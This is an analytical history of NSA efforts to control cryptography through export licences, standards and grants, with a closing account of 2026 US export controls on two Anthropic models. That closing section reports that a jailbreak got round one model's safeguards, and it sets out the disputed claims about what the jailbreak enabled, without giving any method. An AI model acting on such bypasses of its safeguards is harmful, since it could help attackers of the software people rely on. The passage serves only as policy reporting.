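By 1987 the NSA had little power over papers, but it could still influence which cipher products reached the market, through export licences, federal standards and, less effectively, research grants. When the Army tried to keep Shamir's method secret that year, foreigners had been able to read the full DES specification for ten years, but an American company still needed a State Department licence to sell them a machine that ran it.

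### Two lists and one adviser

The State Department licensed exports of munitions, and the Commerce Department licensed exports of "dual-use" items, which have civilian and military uses, according to *Communications Privacy* (1993), a report to a House committee by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office. Companies preferred the Commerce list because its rules were generally looser. Both lists covered cryptography, but most cipher hardware and software stayed on the State Department's munitions list, according to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996).

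This made it harder for a company to argue that its foreign customers could buy the same thing elsewhere. In 1969 Congress had recommended that officials consider foreign availability when they licensed exports, but the recommendation was in the law behind the Commerce list, and arms exports came under a different law.

The NSA advised on which list a product belonged to and whether the State Department should license it. The Defense Department also had to agree before anything could be removed from the munitions list, and on ciphers it relied heavily on the NSA, one of its own agencies. In a review that began in 1990, the State Department proposed giving up control of mass-market software because it thought such programs were impossible to stop at the border. The NSA objected on national security grounds and won.

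### A NATO order for a DES device

Semaphore Communications, a small American company, made network security equipment that used DES. Walker (1994) included its account of a failed sale in his testimony to a Senate subcommittee:

1. In November 1993 a NATO technical centre placed an order, as a first step in a security plan for the whole alliance.
2. The State Department, which Semaphore had asked beforehand, had approved the sale verbally because the goods would go to an American military postal address.
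3. Semaphore submitted its formal licence application.
4. The NSA refused permission to ship. The following April, NATO officials were still trying to change its mind.

The customer was America's own military alliance, and the cipher had been public for 16 years. Semaphore had learned to consult the NSA before spending money on a bid, because it regarded the agency's export office as "the ultimate authority" on licences. When it asked about a contract for Hong Kong's immigration department, the NSA said no. Semaphore's competitors all offered equipment from Racal, a British company.

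Stephen Walker ran another security company and was campaigning against the controls, so he had reason to choose cases that made them look bad. But he had also worked for the NSA and the Pentagon. According to Johnson, Walker told Inman that Pentagon officials wanted the agency to take charge of computer security across the government.

The sale took place after the NSA had lost control of papers, but a company applying for an export licence in 1983 probably had no easier time. By 1993 the government had relaxed its rules slightly, with a quick procedure for products with keys of 40 bits or fewer. Walker (1993) told a House subcommittee that the government generally refused licences for DES, even for friendly countries, unless the buyer was a subsidiary of an American company or wanted the product for financial purposes. Those exceptions helped banks and multinationals, which might otherwise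 have been the most powerful opponents of the controls.

### How export rules affected American customers

No law limited the strength of encryption that a company could sell inside the United States, but Landau explains that the export rules weakened it anyway. Corporate customers wanted encryption built into the computers and programs they were already buying, not a separate cipher product. Manufacturers sold those computers and programs all over the world and disliked selling a strong version at home and a weak one abroad, so they tended to leave strong encryption out.

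Walker's company, Trusted Information Systems, could export its program for encrypting email with DES only to Canada. The British government was interested, so the company offered it a version with a 40-bit key. Landau writes that a personal computer of the time could break a 40-bit key in about a month. The same computer would have needed about 5,500 years to break a DES key, which is 16 bits longer. The British could already get DES at home and politely declined.

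Trusted Information Systems then hired British scientists to write the program again from its published specifications. Walker estimated that the United States would lose about 10,000 sales, worth $2.5 million over several years. A company that could not afford to write its software twice might sensibly leave encryption out of its product.

This indirect effect was probably much weaker before 1987. A bank could put a separate cipher unit on each end of a telephone line, so its American supplier did not have to consider how encryption would affect foreign sales of a product such as a word processor. By 1986 the NSA had certified more than 400 products that used DES to protect voice, data or files, according to the National Research Council, and American buyers of conventional ciphers had plenty of choice. The export rules mattered more to them in the 1990s, when encryption was becoming a feature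 of ordinary software.

### The missing public-key standard

Federal standards set what government agencies buy, so manufacturers who want government customers build to them. Landau notes that industry groups and foreign governments often adopt them too. DES had spread widely as a federal standard, and the NSA could slow the spread of public-key products by preventing a federal standard for public-key cryptography.

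In 1982 the NBS began work on a public-key standard, but it ended the project at the NSA's request, according to GAO. RSA had been public for five years, and professors could teach it to anyone. But federal agencies that wanted to buy it had no standard to put in a contract, and companies that adopted public-key methods had no official guidance on making their products compatible.

DES had taken less than four years from the first call for proposals to publication, but the successor to the NBS did not propose a public-key standard until 1991, nine years after the first attempt. The proposed standard could only sign messages, because the NSA and the FBI objected to including encryption.

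Technical doubts may have played a part in 1982, since Boak had listed several the year before. But the NSA was soon confident enough to use public-key methods itself. Its STU-III secure telephone, introduced in 1987, used a public-key algorithm designed by the agency's engineers. The government and its contractors bought hundreds of thousands of the phones.

### The 1984 directive and the 1987 Act

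The Reagan administration wanted to put the Pentagon in charge of the work that Carter's 1977 directive had divided between the NSA and the Commerce Department. Soviet agents were still intercepting American telephone calls, and officials were beginning to worry about intruders in government computers. Walter Deeley, who took over the NSA's communications security work in 1983, later told Congress that he would rank the United States "in the top half of the Third World countries" at protecting its communications.

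In September 1984 the administration issued National Security Decision Directive 145 (NSDD-145), which made the NSA the national manager for the security of government telecommunications and information systems. A new committee would set policy, and Johnson says that the NSA dominated it and housed its secretariat. The directive extended to "sensitive but not classified" information, and Landau writes that it also covered defence contractors who did no secret work. The NSA told Congress that it was only giving advice, but the contractors disagreed.

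Jack Brooks, the Commerce Department's ally in the House, led the opposition to NSDD-145. His 1965 law had given the NBS its authority over federal computer standards, and the directive put much of that authority under the NSA. Admiral John Poindexter, who had written the directive, was involved in the Iran-Contra scandal over secret arms sales to Iran, and White House officials feared that questioning him about computers would lead to questions about the scandal. Congress passed the Computer Security Act in 1987.

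| | Classified and defence systems | Other sensitive federal data | Private sector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carter's directive, 1977 | NSA | Commerce | Commerce |
| NSDD-145, 1984 | NSA | NSA | NBS, with advice from the NSA |
| Computer Security Act, 1987 | NSA | NBS, with advice from the NSA | NBS |

The Act returned responsibility to civilians, but the NBS, renamed NIST in 1988, still depended on the NSA's expertise to evaluate ciphers. In 1989 the two agencies set up a working group with three members from each. The group could refer disputes to the secretaries of commerce and defense, or to the president. NIST's members asked for a public-key standard at the first meeting. Thirteen months and 18 meetings later, they complained that they were getting nowhere and that the obstacles were not technical.

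NSDD-145 and the Computer Security Act covered equipment and the information it protected, and neither required anyone to submit a paper for review. While the NSA was fighting hard over standards, it left academic publication to a voluntary system.

### The banks keep DES

In the mid-1980s the NSA announced that it would stop endorsing DES products after 1988. It wanted to promote modules that contained secret ciphers and would not work with DES. This fitted Deeley's plan to have private manufacturers build chips containing the agency's encryption into their equipment.

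The change could have made encryption easier to control through export licensing, although the surviving accounts do not give this as the NSA's motive. Anyone, including a company in Munich, could program DES from the published standard, but a secret cipher in a sealed module would have been much harder to copy.

Banks objected to the cost of replacing DES. Both ends of a line must use the same cipher, so a bank that changed its equipment would have had to persuade every bank it exchanged messages with to change too, or run two systems side by side. According to Johnson, the NSA formally proposed a more sophisticated cipher in 1987, and the banks, which had invested a good deal of money in DES, asked that no changes be made for the time being. NIST recertified DES in 1988. The National Research Council lists the dispute among the reasons for the Computer Security Act.

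This is the clearest case of commercial demand defeating the NSA, but the banks were protecting their existing equipment, not anyone's right to publish.

### Grants

The NSA gained less influence through funding than through standards. The Office of Naval Research promised to coordinate its cryptography grants with the agency, but that promise did not bind the NSF, so a researcher who did not want the NSA involved could apply there.

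In 1980 the NSA offered to take over all federal funding of unclassified cryptography research, after Leonard Adleman, one of the inventors of RSA, had asked the NSF for a grant that included such work. The NSA could then have reviewed every proposal for secrecy, including those from people who would never have sent it a finished paper. The National Research Council reports that people disagree about how much this was a power struggle between the two agencies. The White House decided that both would continue to fund the research.

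The NSA started its own grant programme, and Hellman was one of the first applicants. A grant can require researchers to submit results for review before publication, and such clauses had already caused disputes between universities and the government. But they bind only researchers who accept the grant, and a mathematician with a university salary could work without the money. In 1982 the National Academy of Sciences recommended limits on using research contracts to control scientific information.

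### Preference or fallback

The NSA may have concentrated on products because they were what it cared about, or because it had failed to control papers. Johnson supports the second explanation, writing that the agency "hunted diligently for a way to stop cryptography from going public". "Going public" could include commercial machines, since the NSA used "public cryptography" for both machines and papers, but Johnson's first example is a proposal to use the export rules against publication. The draft Act of 1978 and the attempt to take over research funding were also aimed at research, which the NSA would probably have left alone if it had been content to control products.

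Products also probably mattered more to the NSA than papers, because it read foreign messages that real machines had enciphered. A paper could reduce the intelligence the agency gathered only after somebody had turned the idea into a product and a foreign government had bought it and used it properly. *Encryption Policy and Market Trends*, a later review, points out that governments mostly broke the codes of other governments and that few people used encryption domestically. Export controls therefore covered most of the traffic the NSA wanted to read and inconvenienced few Americans.

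The NSA's earlier behaviour fits this view. Cipher equipment was on the munitions list, under a 1954 law, long before Diffie and Hellman published their work. In the DES negotiations, the agency accepted that the cipher would be public and concentrated on key length. G Group's argument for leaving academic papers alone also rested on which machines foreign governments would buy.

But published papers made products harder to control, because a foreign manufacturer that could read about RSA in a journal did not need to import it from the United States. The more the NSA cared about the machines its targets used, the more reason it had to want the papers kept secret. Its efforts to restrict publication are therefore compatible with a strong preference for controlling products.

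The order of events is also inconclusive. The NSA stopped the public-key standard and gained new powers under NSDD-145 after its draft law had failed, as one would expect if these were fallbacks. But the timing could also be because public-key products were only then becoming practical and Reagan's election had given the Pentagon a more sympathetic White House.

Most likely, the NSA always wanted to control exports of machines, and came to rely on export controls because it could not control papers. If Congress had passed the draft Act, the agency would almost certainly have kept the munitions list too. The NSA did not willingly give up control over papers in exchange for export licensing, though licensing made the loss easier to bear.

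### Counting the products

Johnson ends his account of the dispute with a sign that the export controls had failed. He cites a March 1994 study that found some 1,952 encryption products "developed and distributed in thirty-three countries". If that is right, the market for them was huge within a few years of the Computer Security Act.

The number is almost certainly wrong. The Software Publishers Association, an American trade body, began a survey of encryption products in May 1993, and Walker reported the results to Congress twice. *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* (Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar, 2016) gives the result of a later search by researchers at George Washington University.

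| Source of the count | Foreign products | American products | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, October 1993 | 264 | 288 | 552 |
| Walker, May 1994 | 340 | 423 | 763 |
| George Washington University, 1999 | 805 | – | – |
| Johnson, for March 1994 | – | – | 1,952 |

Johnson's total is more than two and a half times the one Walker gave two months later. Even in 1999, after the internet had created a much larger market, researchers found only 805 products outside the United States. Johnson's figure of 33 countries does match Walker's 763 products, which came from companies in at least 33 countries, so Johnson very probably had the same survey in mind and used a wrong figure for the products. But many of those companies were only distributors, and the foreign products themselves came from 22 countries.

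The correct figures still show that DES had spread beyond the reach of American export controls. Of the 340 foreign products, 155 used it. Walker's staff ordered DES programs from Britain, Denmark, Germany and Israel and received them within days. GAO was more cautious, and thought many countries' rules might be as strict as the American ones, though several countries' appeared looser.

Officials also argued that foreign products were worse. The Cato Institute, which opposed the controls, quotes a Commerce Department report's conclusion that American encryption was superior "on the whole". The evidence was a classified survey of 28 products, and the government blacked out its analysis of the foreign ones in the public copies. Walker's company examined several foreign programs and found that they ran DES correctly but took shortcuts in how they used it. Some began every encryption with the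 same starting value or made the key from a phrase the user typed, which is easier to guess than a random key. Walker said that American commercial products took the same shortcuts.

The controls hindered American companies far more than they hindered the spread of DES. In one case, the government itself made the cipher available abroad. NIST published a standard for generating passwords that contained a DES program. Anyone could mail the printed version abroad. NIST then put the same text on the internet without an export warning, and computers in Denmark, Britain and Taiwan copied it. When somebody pointed out the mistake, NIST moved the file and added a notice that exporting the program from the United States was illegal. Foreign computers were soon offering the program with the notice included.

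All these counts come from 1993 or later, so they cannot show how far foreign products had spread by 1987. They also measure what customers could buy, which is a poor guide to what they used. For the NSA, the important question was how much foreign traffic it could still read, and the public evidence on that is little more than Inman's recollection that foreign users were slow to adopt the new methods. Export licensing may have contributed to the delay, but so did weak demand. Landau thinks encryption spread slowly largely because internet payments, which made it indispensable, did not take off until the mid-1990s.

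## How far each explanation accounts for the outcome

Historians and participants often explain different parts of the NSA's defeat over academic publishing, so their accounts conflict less than they seem to. Some explain why outsiders took up cryptography. Others explain why the NSA's draft law failed, or why the agency stopped pressing researchers.

### What each account treats as decisive

Landau argues that private industry started working on secure systems in the 1970s because computers were about to enter everyday dealings with consumers. That explains why there were papers that worried the NSA, but not why the government let people publish them.

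Johnson's NSA history gives politics as the main reason. In his account, neither Congress nor the Carter White House wanted to give the Pentagon more control. He had the agency's files and interviews with its officials, so he was closer to the decisions than anyone else, but his sources gave him only the agency's side.

Another episode in his book supports him. On 26 August 1977, weeks after Inman became director, the NSA and the CIA signed an agreement that put nearly all American interception of foreign signals under the NSA's central management. A House Appropriations Committee investigator, Charles Snodgrass, had demanded the merger to save money, and Inman bargained knowing that Congress or the White House might step in on his side. The NSA could therefore win a hard fight in Washington that summer when it had a patron, but it had no patron for restricting mathematics papers. The comparison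 is loose, because the agreement took nothing away from private citizens.

Landau gives another reason for the White House's reluctance, one that has little to do with academics. President Ford had put the NSA in charge of developing secure microwave links for the whole country. Carter's officials worried about the cost, then estimated at $1 billion to $2 billion. They also thought Ford's plan would favour AT&T, which the government was then suing under antitrust law, because AT&T could afford to bury its cables and smaller companies could not.

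Foley concludes that free speech was the deciding factor. She bases this on a 2013 interview with the computer scientist Peter Denning, and Hellman's recollections support it. Corrigan-Gibbs similarly concludes that the researchers realised they could win as long as the argument took place in public. Both accounts rely largely on the memories of people on the winning side. Steven Aftergood, an expert on government secrecy, told Corrigan-Gibbs that a researcher with a breakthrough wants people to know about it and is therefore "an interested party".

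Inman's memories should be treated with the same caution, and his remark about supply without demand does not explain why the NSA lost. He has also changed his mind about the policy, telling Corrigan-Gibbs that if he were deciding now, he would want to know how quickly researchers could supply systems that protected companies' information as well as the government's.

Diffie and Landau's *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (2000) gives more weight to the Public Cryptography Study Group. It says the NSA hoped the group would recommend legal restraints, but the group proposed only voluntary review. An endorsement from a body set up by the universities' own association would have helped the agency in Congress. But Inman's draft Act had failed before the group began work in 1980, so the group's refusal confirmed that defeat rather than causing it.

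### A model of states, firms and researchers

Leung's Oxford thesis, *Who will govern artificial intelligence?* (2019), looks for a pattern that holds across what she calls strategic general purpose technologies, which have many uses, great economic value and a substantial effect on national security. She follows the state, firms and researchers as a technology emerges, spreads commercially and then becomes the subject of political conflict. Research money, the capacity to innovate, legislation and public concern help or constrain each actor.

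She tests the model on American aerospace, biotechnology and cryptography. In all three, firms gradually replaced the state as the main source of research money. She also expects that as a technology matures, the state will try harder to stop researchers from spreading knowledge, and in her summary table she marks cryptography as confirming this.

In her own narrative, officials quickly recognise that they cannot stop publication, and in the 1980s the NSA turns most of its attention to companies' products and leaves researchers "largely unmonitored". This is roughly the opposite of a growing conflict. The model fits companies better, because their disputes with the government over exports did get worse.

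Leung suggests that the small number of cryptographers may explain why legislation constrained them so little. This seems unlikely to be the main reason, because a few dozen people at a handful of universities are easier to watch and frighten than a large profession. She also found the evidence on public concern inconsistent across her three cases, which is a reason not to generalise from Hellman's success with the press.

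She writes that the legal category protecting nuclear secrets "came to be extended to cryptography research". If correct, this would change the whole comparison with nuclear weapons, but it contradicts both Foley and the opinion of Stanford's lawyer. Inman also complained in his 1979 speech that the government had "too little" power over private cryptology. He would hardly have done so, or had a bill drafted, if the nuclear law already covered ciphers.

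### What nuclear secrecy had

Hellman has compared his work to the development of the atomic bomb. The documentary *Day After Trinity* disturbed him because it showed Manhattan Project scientists explaining why they had carried on after Germany's defeat. He thought they had decided what they wanted to do and then found reasons for it. He told Corrigan-Gibbs that he would still have done most of what he did, but that "it could have been something as bad as inventing nuclear weapons".

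The most obvious difference is the Atomic Energy Act's "born secret" rule, which made nuclear weapons information classified from its creation. Cryptography had no such rule, but NSA officials sometimes behaved as if it did. In 1977, according to Leung, they told Fred Weingarten of the National Science Foundation that federal law gave the agency exclusive control over cryptography research. When he challenged this, they backed down and asked to review grant proposals. An NSF grantee had already asked in 1975 whether the NSA alone had legal authority to fund such work, according to the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982).

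Congress passed the law restricting nuclear information in 1946, a year after Hiroshima had made its danger clear. Leung finds that American rules on hazardous biological research likewise tightened after the anthrax attacks of 2001. The NSA had no comparable event to point to, and it could not publicly describe the harm it feared without revealing which foreign ciphers it read.

Building a nuclear bomb takes plutonium or highly enriched uranium as well as a design, and the plants that make these materials are expensive and hard to hide. Controlling the materials therefore keeps most people from building a bomb even if a design leaks. Johnson's NSA history claims something similar for cryptology up to the Second World War, when only governments had the resources to do it seriously. Computers later made it possible to design ciphers without those resources, though breaking ciphers on a large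 scale still took a government's budget. Once a cipher is published, a competent programmer has nearly everything needed to use it, so secrecy about ciphers would have had to work almost perfectly.

Civilian demand also made the subject hard to define. No private company had a lawful use for a hydrogen bomb, but Diffie and Landau point out that a cipher good enough for a billion-dollar bank transfer looks just like one good enough for a top-secret message. A law against publishing strong ciphers would have covered both. A narrower law would have needed a list of forbidden topics, which the NSA did not want to give anyone. Corrigan-Gibbs reports that Hellman had earlier tried to avoid encroaching on the agency's work, but its staff would not tell him which areas of research to avoid.

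### *The Progressive* and the law that cryptography never had

In 1979 the American magazine *The Progressive* planned to print an article by a writer named Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works, but a court temporarily barred it. According to Diffie and Landau, a far less competent article on the subject then appeared independently, and the government had the case dismissed as moot. The courts have never ruled on whether the born-secret provision is constitutional.

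Diffie and Landau are too confident in thinking that the government dropped the case because it was virtually certain to lose. A judge had considered its argument strong enough for a temporary ban. The second article also gave the government an ordinary reason to stop, since banning one magazine no longer kept much secret. Diffie had also spent years opposing an argument similar to the government's.

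The case is a good test of what a cryptography statute could have done, because controlling uranium could not stop a magazine from publishing, so the government had to rely on the law alone. Harmon had said the year before that officials who wanted to stop a cryptography paper should go to court promptly. Here officials did go to court, backed by a specific Act of Congress, but they only delayed publication.

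If Congress had passed the NSA's draft Act, the agency could probably have delayed papers too. Much of the delay would have come without any trial, because Stanford's lawyer could not have told Hellman that publication was legal. The university promised to defend him against a doubtful regulation, but it might not have done so against a clear statute. Graduate students would have had even more to fear than they did in 1977.

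An order restricting publication achieves little once someone else publishes the same work, as usually happened in cryptography. In 1982, two groups, one of them in Israel, reported attacks on the same family of ciphers at the same conference. The draft Act also limited any restriction to five years, so a paper stopped in 1979 could have been published by 1984. A judge willing to stop a magazine from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb also might not have stopped a mathematician from publishing a method that banks wanted to use.

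A statute would therefore probably have held back American publication for several years without ending it. Free publication by the mid-1980s would then have been doubtful, so the failure to get a law is an important part of the explanation.

### The explanations side by side

"Outcome" in the last column means that American academics could publish cryptography without a licence by the mid-1980s.

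| Explanation | Began to operate | What it could have prevented | Best evidence for | Best evidence against | Outcome likely without it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business demand | 1971 | Withdrawal of a cipher already in use | Commercial uses attracted Diffie and Hellman; banks kept DES | Products stayed under licence | Perhaps, but later |
| Constitutional doubt | October 1977 | Prosecution of an author; compulsory licensing | Justice Department lawyers objected under Carter and Reagan | Their 1978 advice stayed confidential until 1980; optics papers withdrawn in 1982 | Doubtful |
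| Press coverage | Late 1977 | Secrecy orders on single inventions | Scrambler order lifted a month after a news story | White House review began earlier | Probably |
| Research abroad | 1981 | A second attempt at licensing | Shamir broke a Stanford cipher from Israel | The draft Act had already failed | Probably |
| Export controls | 1954 | A harder fight over papers | NSA fought for product controls and left papers to voluntary review | NSA had tried to control papers as well | Cannot tell |
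| Action came too late | 1976 | Suppression of the founding papers | NSA acted after publication each time | Congress restricted bomb data after fission was public | Probably, since acting sooner would not have given the NSA a law |
| Divided government | 1977 | A law against publication | Nobody seriously considered the draft Act | Reagan's friendlier White House produced no such law either | Unlikely |

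Divided government is the most important explanation for the NSA's retreat of 1977–1981. Without a law giving it authority over academic cryptography, the NSA depended on persuasion, other agencies' powers and researchers' ignorance of their rights. The White House and leading members of Congress had their own reasons for not giving it that authority, some of which concerned trade and telephone companies.

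The NSA acted after the founding ideas had been published and could not be withdrawn, which made its retreat easier to accept. Doubts about whether restrictions were constitutional encouraged Hellman to speak and later made a prosecution unattractive. Press coverage made individual secrecy orders harder to sustain. Business demand contributed earlier, by giving people a reason to enter the field. Research abroad had barely begun to matter when the NSA retreated.

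### Why the NSA did not try again

Divided government explains less after 1981. The Reagan administration was much more willing to give the NSA authority, and the agency took advantage of this. Leung quotes a 1992 memorandum in which Clinton Brooks, an assistant to the NSA's director, wrote that the agency "engineered" the 1984 directive on information systems security. If it could do that, it could presumably also have asked for a law restricting publication, but there is no sign that it did.

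Leung nevertheless thinks Reagan strengthened the NSA's power over publication, partly through an April 1982 executive order that removed a requirement to weigh the public interest against national security before classifying information. This made classification easier, but only for information the government already controlled, which did not include a professor's own ideas.

The Justice Department's objections, research abroad, voluntary review and export licensing probably all discouraged another attempt at legislation. They operated at the same time, so the absence of a second bill cannot show which mattered most.

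One dispute from this later period is better evidence of what protected a paper when the NSA objected strongly. Ralph Merkle, Hellman's former student, was working at Xerox's research centre when he wrote a paper on much faster encryption that also explained in detail how the cipher behind DES worked. According to Leung, the NSA demanded that the paper be suppressed and Xerox complied. A reviewer who objected to the suppression put a copy on the internet, and the agency withdrew its demand.

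Merkle's employer, a large company, agreed to the NSA's request not to publish his paper, whereas Stanford had offered to go to court about ten years earlier. This is further evidence that business demand did not protect authors. The First Amendment gave Merkle little protection either, because his employer was free to agree. The paper came out because a reviewer had a copy and could distribute it widely. Computer networks had made it even harder for the NSA to contain papers, since a manuscript could now spread before publication.

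### Where the evidence runs out

No known document explains why the government did not prosecute Hellman after he spoke at Cornell. If officials considered it and decided that the law was too weak, constitutional doubt should rank higher among the explanations for the first period. If they never considered it, the doubt protected him only by giving him the confidence to speak.

The number of papers the threats prevented is also unknown. Browne noticed the postdoctoral students who stayed silent at Cornell, but someone who moved to another subject left no record. If many people did this, the threats were more effective than their weak legal basis would imply, and academic cryptography in the early 1980s was less free than its journals suggest.

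The NSA's own account is incomplete on sensitive points. Even the less heavily censored copy of Johnson's NSA history includes only the first few words of a sentence about Hellman and Diffie.

Export controls are the hardest to rank, because historians cannot separate their effect on foreign governments' ciphers from the effect of weak demand using the public record. To do so, they would need records of which foreign ciphers the NSA could read in the 1980s and when it lost the ability to read them.

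## June 2026: The United States requires export licences for two AI models

Export licensing was the NSA's most durable power over cryptography. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department, which licenses dual-use exports, used a related power against two AI models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, made by the American company Anthropic. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes this as the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time.

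Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Anthropic offered Fable to the public with safeguards meant to prevent uses such as finding software flaws to attack. Mythos lacks some of those safeguards, and only a limited group of customers could use it.

### A voluntary order and a compulsory letter

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order inviting AI developers to show the government their most advanced models before release. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that developers could offer a model to the government for up to 30 days before giving it to trusted partners. Developers could refuse, as cryptographers could when the NSA asked to see their papers in the 1980s.

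Anthropic released Fable the following week. Another company then told officials about a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), the company was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies some of its computing power. An official quoted in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) said the administration had unsuccessfully asked Anthropic to pause the release.

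At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. NewsTimes' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reproduces its main sentence. Until further notice, the company had to apply for a licence before exporting either model to any country or transferring it to any "foreign person", wherever they were. Foreign persons included anyone in the United States who was neither a citizen nor a permanent resident, even if they worked for Anthropic.

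The two sides disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said it allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a request to read some code and fix its flaws, which turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. On 18 June members of the House of Representatives asked for the technical evaluations behind the decision and asked whether other public models had the same capability, including open-weight models, which anyone can download and run (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls*, 2026). Both sides had a stake in the dispute, and without those evaluations outsiders could not tell which account was closer to the truth.

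### Switching off a service

Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it shut off both models for all customers within hours. In principle it could have applied for licences, but it said hundreds of millions of people had access to Fable. Even customers based in the United States could have caused a violation. Greenberg Traurig point out that a company's internal tools might automatically pass a foreign employee's request to Fable.

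The order worked so quickly because Fable ran on computers that Anthropic controlled, and its users reached it over the internet without having a copy of the model. A letter to one company could therefore cut everyone off. Nobody could have recalled Diffie and Hellman's paper from foreign libraries in the same way.

Lutnick's letter concerned the two models and did not require anyone to clear a research paper. But it did affect research inside Anthropic, because foreign staff could no longer work with the models unless the company obtained a licence. Rozenshtein, a law professor, warned that such a control might exclude some of the people needed to fix the problem.

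### Military intelligence and emerging technology

Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds that Lutnick claimed:

- The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security.
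- The department's export regulations let it tell a company that it needs a licence for a particular item if there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia.

Lawyers call a notice of the second kind an "is informed" letter, which takes effect immediately, without the usual period for public comment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department had often used such letters to restrict sales of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, but the letter to Anthropic covered every foreigner in the world.

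Such a broad requirement was hard to justify with a rule about military intelligence in a short list of countries. Mayer Brown thought there was some public evidence for the risk, given what the models could reportedly do, but knew of no precedent for applying the rule to everyone. The official who spoke to Axios also gave a reason that does not match the legal one, saying the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, which might take a few weeks. That would be a reason to delay access for Americans too, since they can also attack government computers.

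On the emerging technology ground, the House members asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process in the 2018 Act. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), answered part of this at a House hearing in July. He said that there had been no interagency review and that none was required (S&P Global, 2026).

### Whether using a model is an export

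Suppose a programmer in Toronto asks Fable to check some code. Her request travels to the United States and an answer travels back, but the model stays where it is. Rozenshtein distinguishes three things the government might be trying to control in such a case.

| Possible export | Whom a control would affect | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights, the numbers that make it work | Foreign staff who can get at them | Ordinary users never receive them |
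| Dangerous answers, such as working attack code | Foreign users who receive them | Lutnick's letter did not specify any kind of answer |
| Any use of the running model | Every foreign user | The department had long advised that remote use of software was not an export |

Weights fit export law best, because anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model independently. The Biden administration created a control category for weights in its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, but in May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

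The claim that export rules cover remote use surprised lawyers most. BIS had issued opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that companies took to mean the rules did not cover it. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) summarises the position that a company could let foreigners use software on an American server as long as they could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology. The Toronto programmer would have met these conditions by receiving only an answer.

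The government's best reply is probably distillation, which means training another model on a model's answers to a huge number of questions. Anthropic itself had complained that Chinese laboratories did this. If enough answers can reproduce much of a model's ability, selling answers begins to resemble selling the model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that this argument would succeed, and compares distillation with the rules for ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and computers run a translated version called object code. Giving a foreigner in the United States controlled source code can count as an export, but giving him object code does not, even though a patient engineer can work back from it to the source code. If that possibility does not make sharing object code an export, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation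 should make each use of a model an export.

Congress was also considering a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give BIS the power Lutnick seemed to assume it had. The House had passed it on 12 January by 369 votes to 22. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) explains that the bill would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items as well as their export. The vote suggests most members thought existing law did not go far enough, though a bill passed by only one house is weak evidence of what an older law means.

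### Trusted partners and a customer's lawsuit

Anthropic complied with the letter and did not challenge it in court. It called the order a misunderstanding and negotiated with the government every day. It was already fighting the Pentagon in court over an earlier blacklisting, so it was willing to sue the administration in some cases.

One of its customers, Legion LegalTech, sued instead. Legion, an American company that makes software for lawyers, employed Canadian programmers in Canada. It filed *Legion LegalTech v. United States* in federal court in Washington on 23 June and asked the judge to cancel the order. It argued that the order exceeded the Commerce Department's powers and, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*, that no existing export category covered access to a model hosted online. In its filing, quoted in Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's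 advanced models*, Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential". Legion had a strong incentive to describe its losses that way because it was seeking an urgent court order, and Anthropic's older models were still available.

Three days later, before any ruling, Lutnick relaxed the order. He let approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff use Mythos 5 without a licence. Anthropic said these organisations operate and defend critical infrastructure. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) notes that the restrictions on Fable 5 remained. Mythos 5 returned first, although it had fewer safeguards, because the government could check who was using it.

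OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, released its GPT-5.6 model the same day. At the government's request, it limited the release to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI called this a short-term step, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the process was not "quite" optimal. Some commentators had suspected that the administration was singling out Anthropic, particularly after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June letter. OpenAI's limited release weakens that suspicion but does not remove it, because OpenAI received a request while Anthropic received an order with penalties. But Anthropic had first refused a request, which would have made it harder for OpenAI to refuse its own.

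Legion's chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, had said he was suing because the government could do the same to another company. *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reported on 7 July that Legion had voluntarily dropped its claims. No court therefore tested the legal theory behind the letter, just as none had tested the export rules on cryptography papers in the early 1980s.

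### Why Commerce withdrew the letter

Lutnick withdrew the letter on 30 June, 18 days after sending it. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes his official reason, which was the bureau's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models. In a letter that Reuters saw, he also listed what Anthropic had agreed to do:

- look for security risks and deal with them;
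- cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models;
- report malicious activity to the government.

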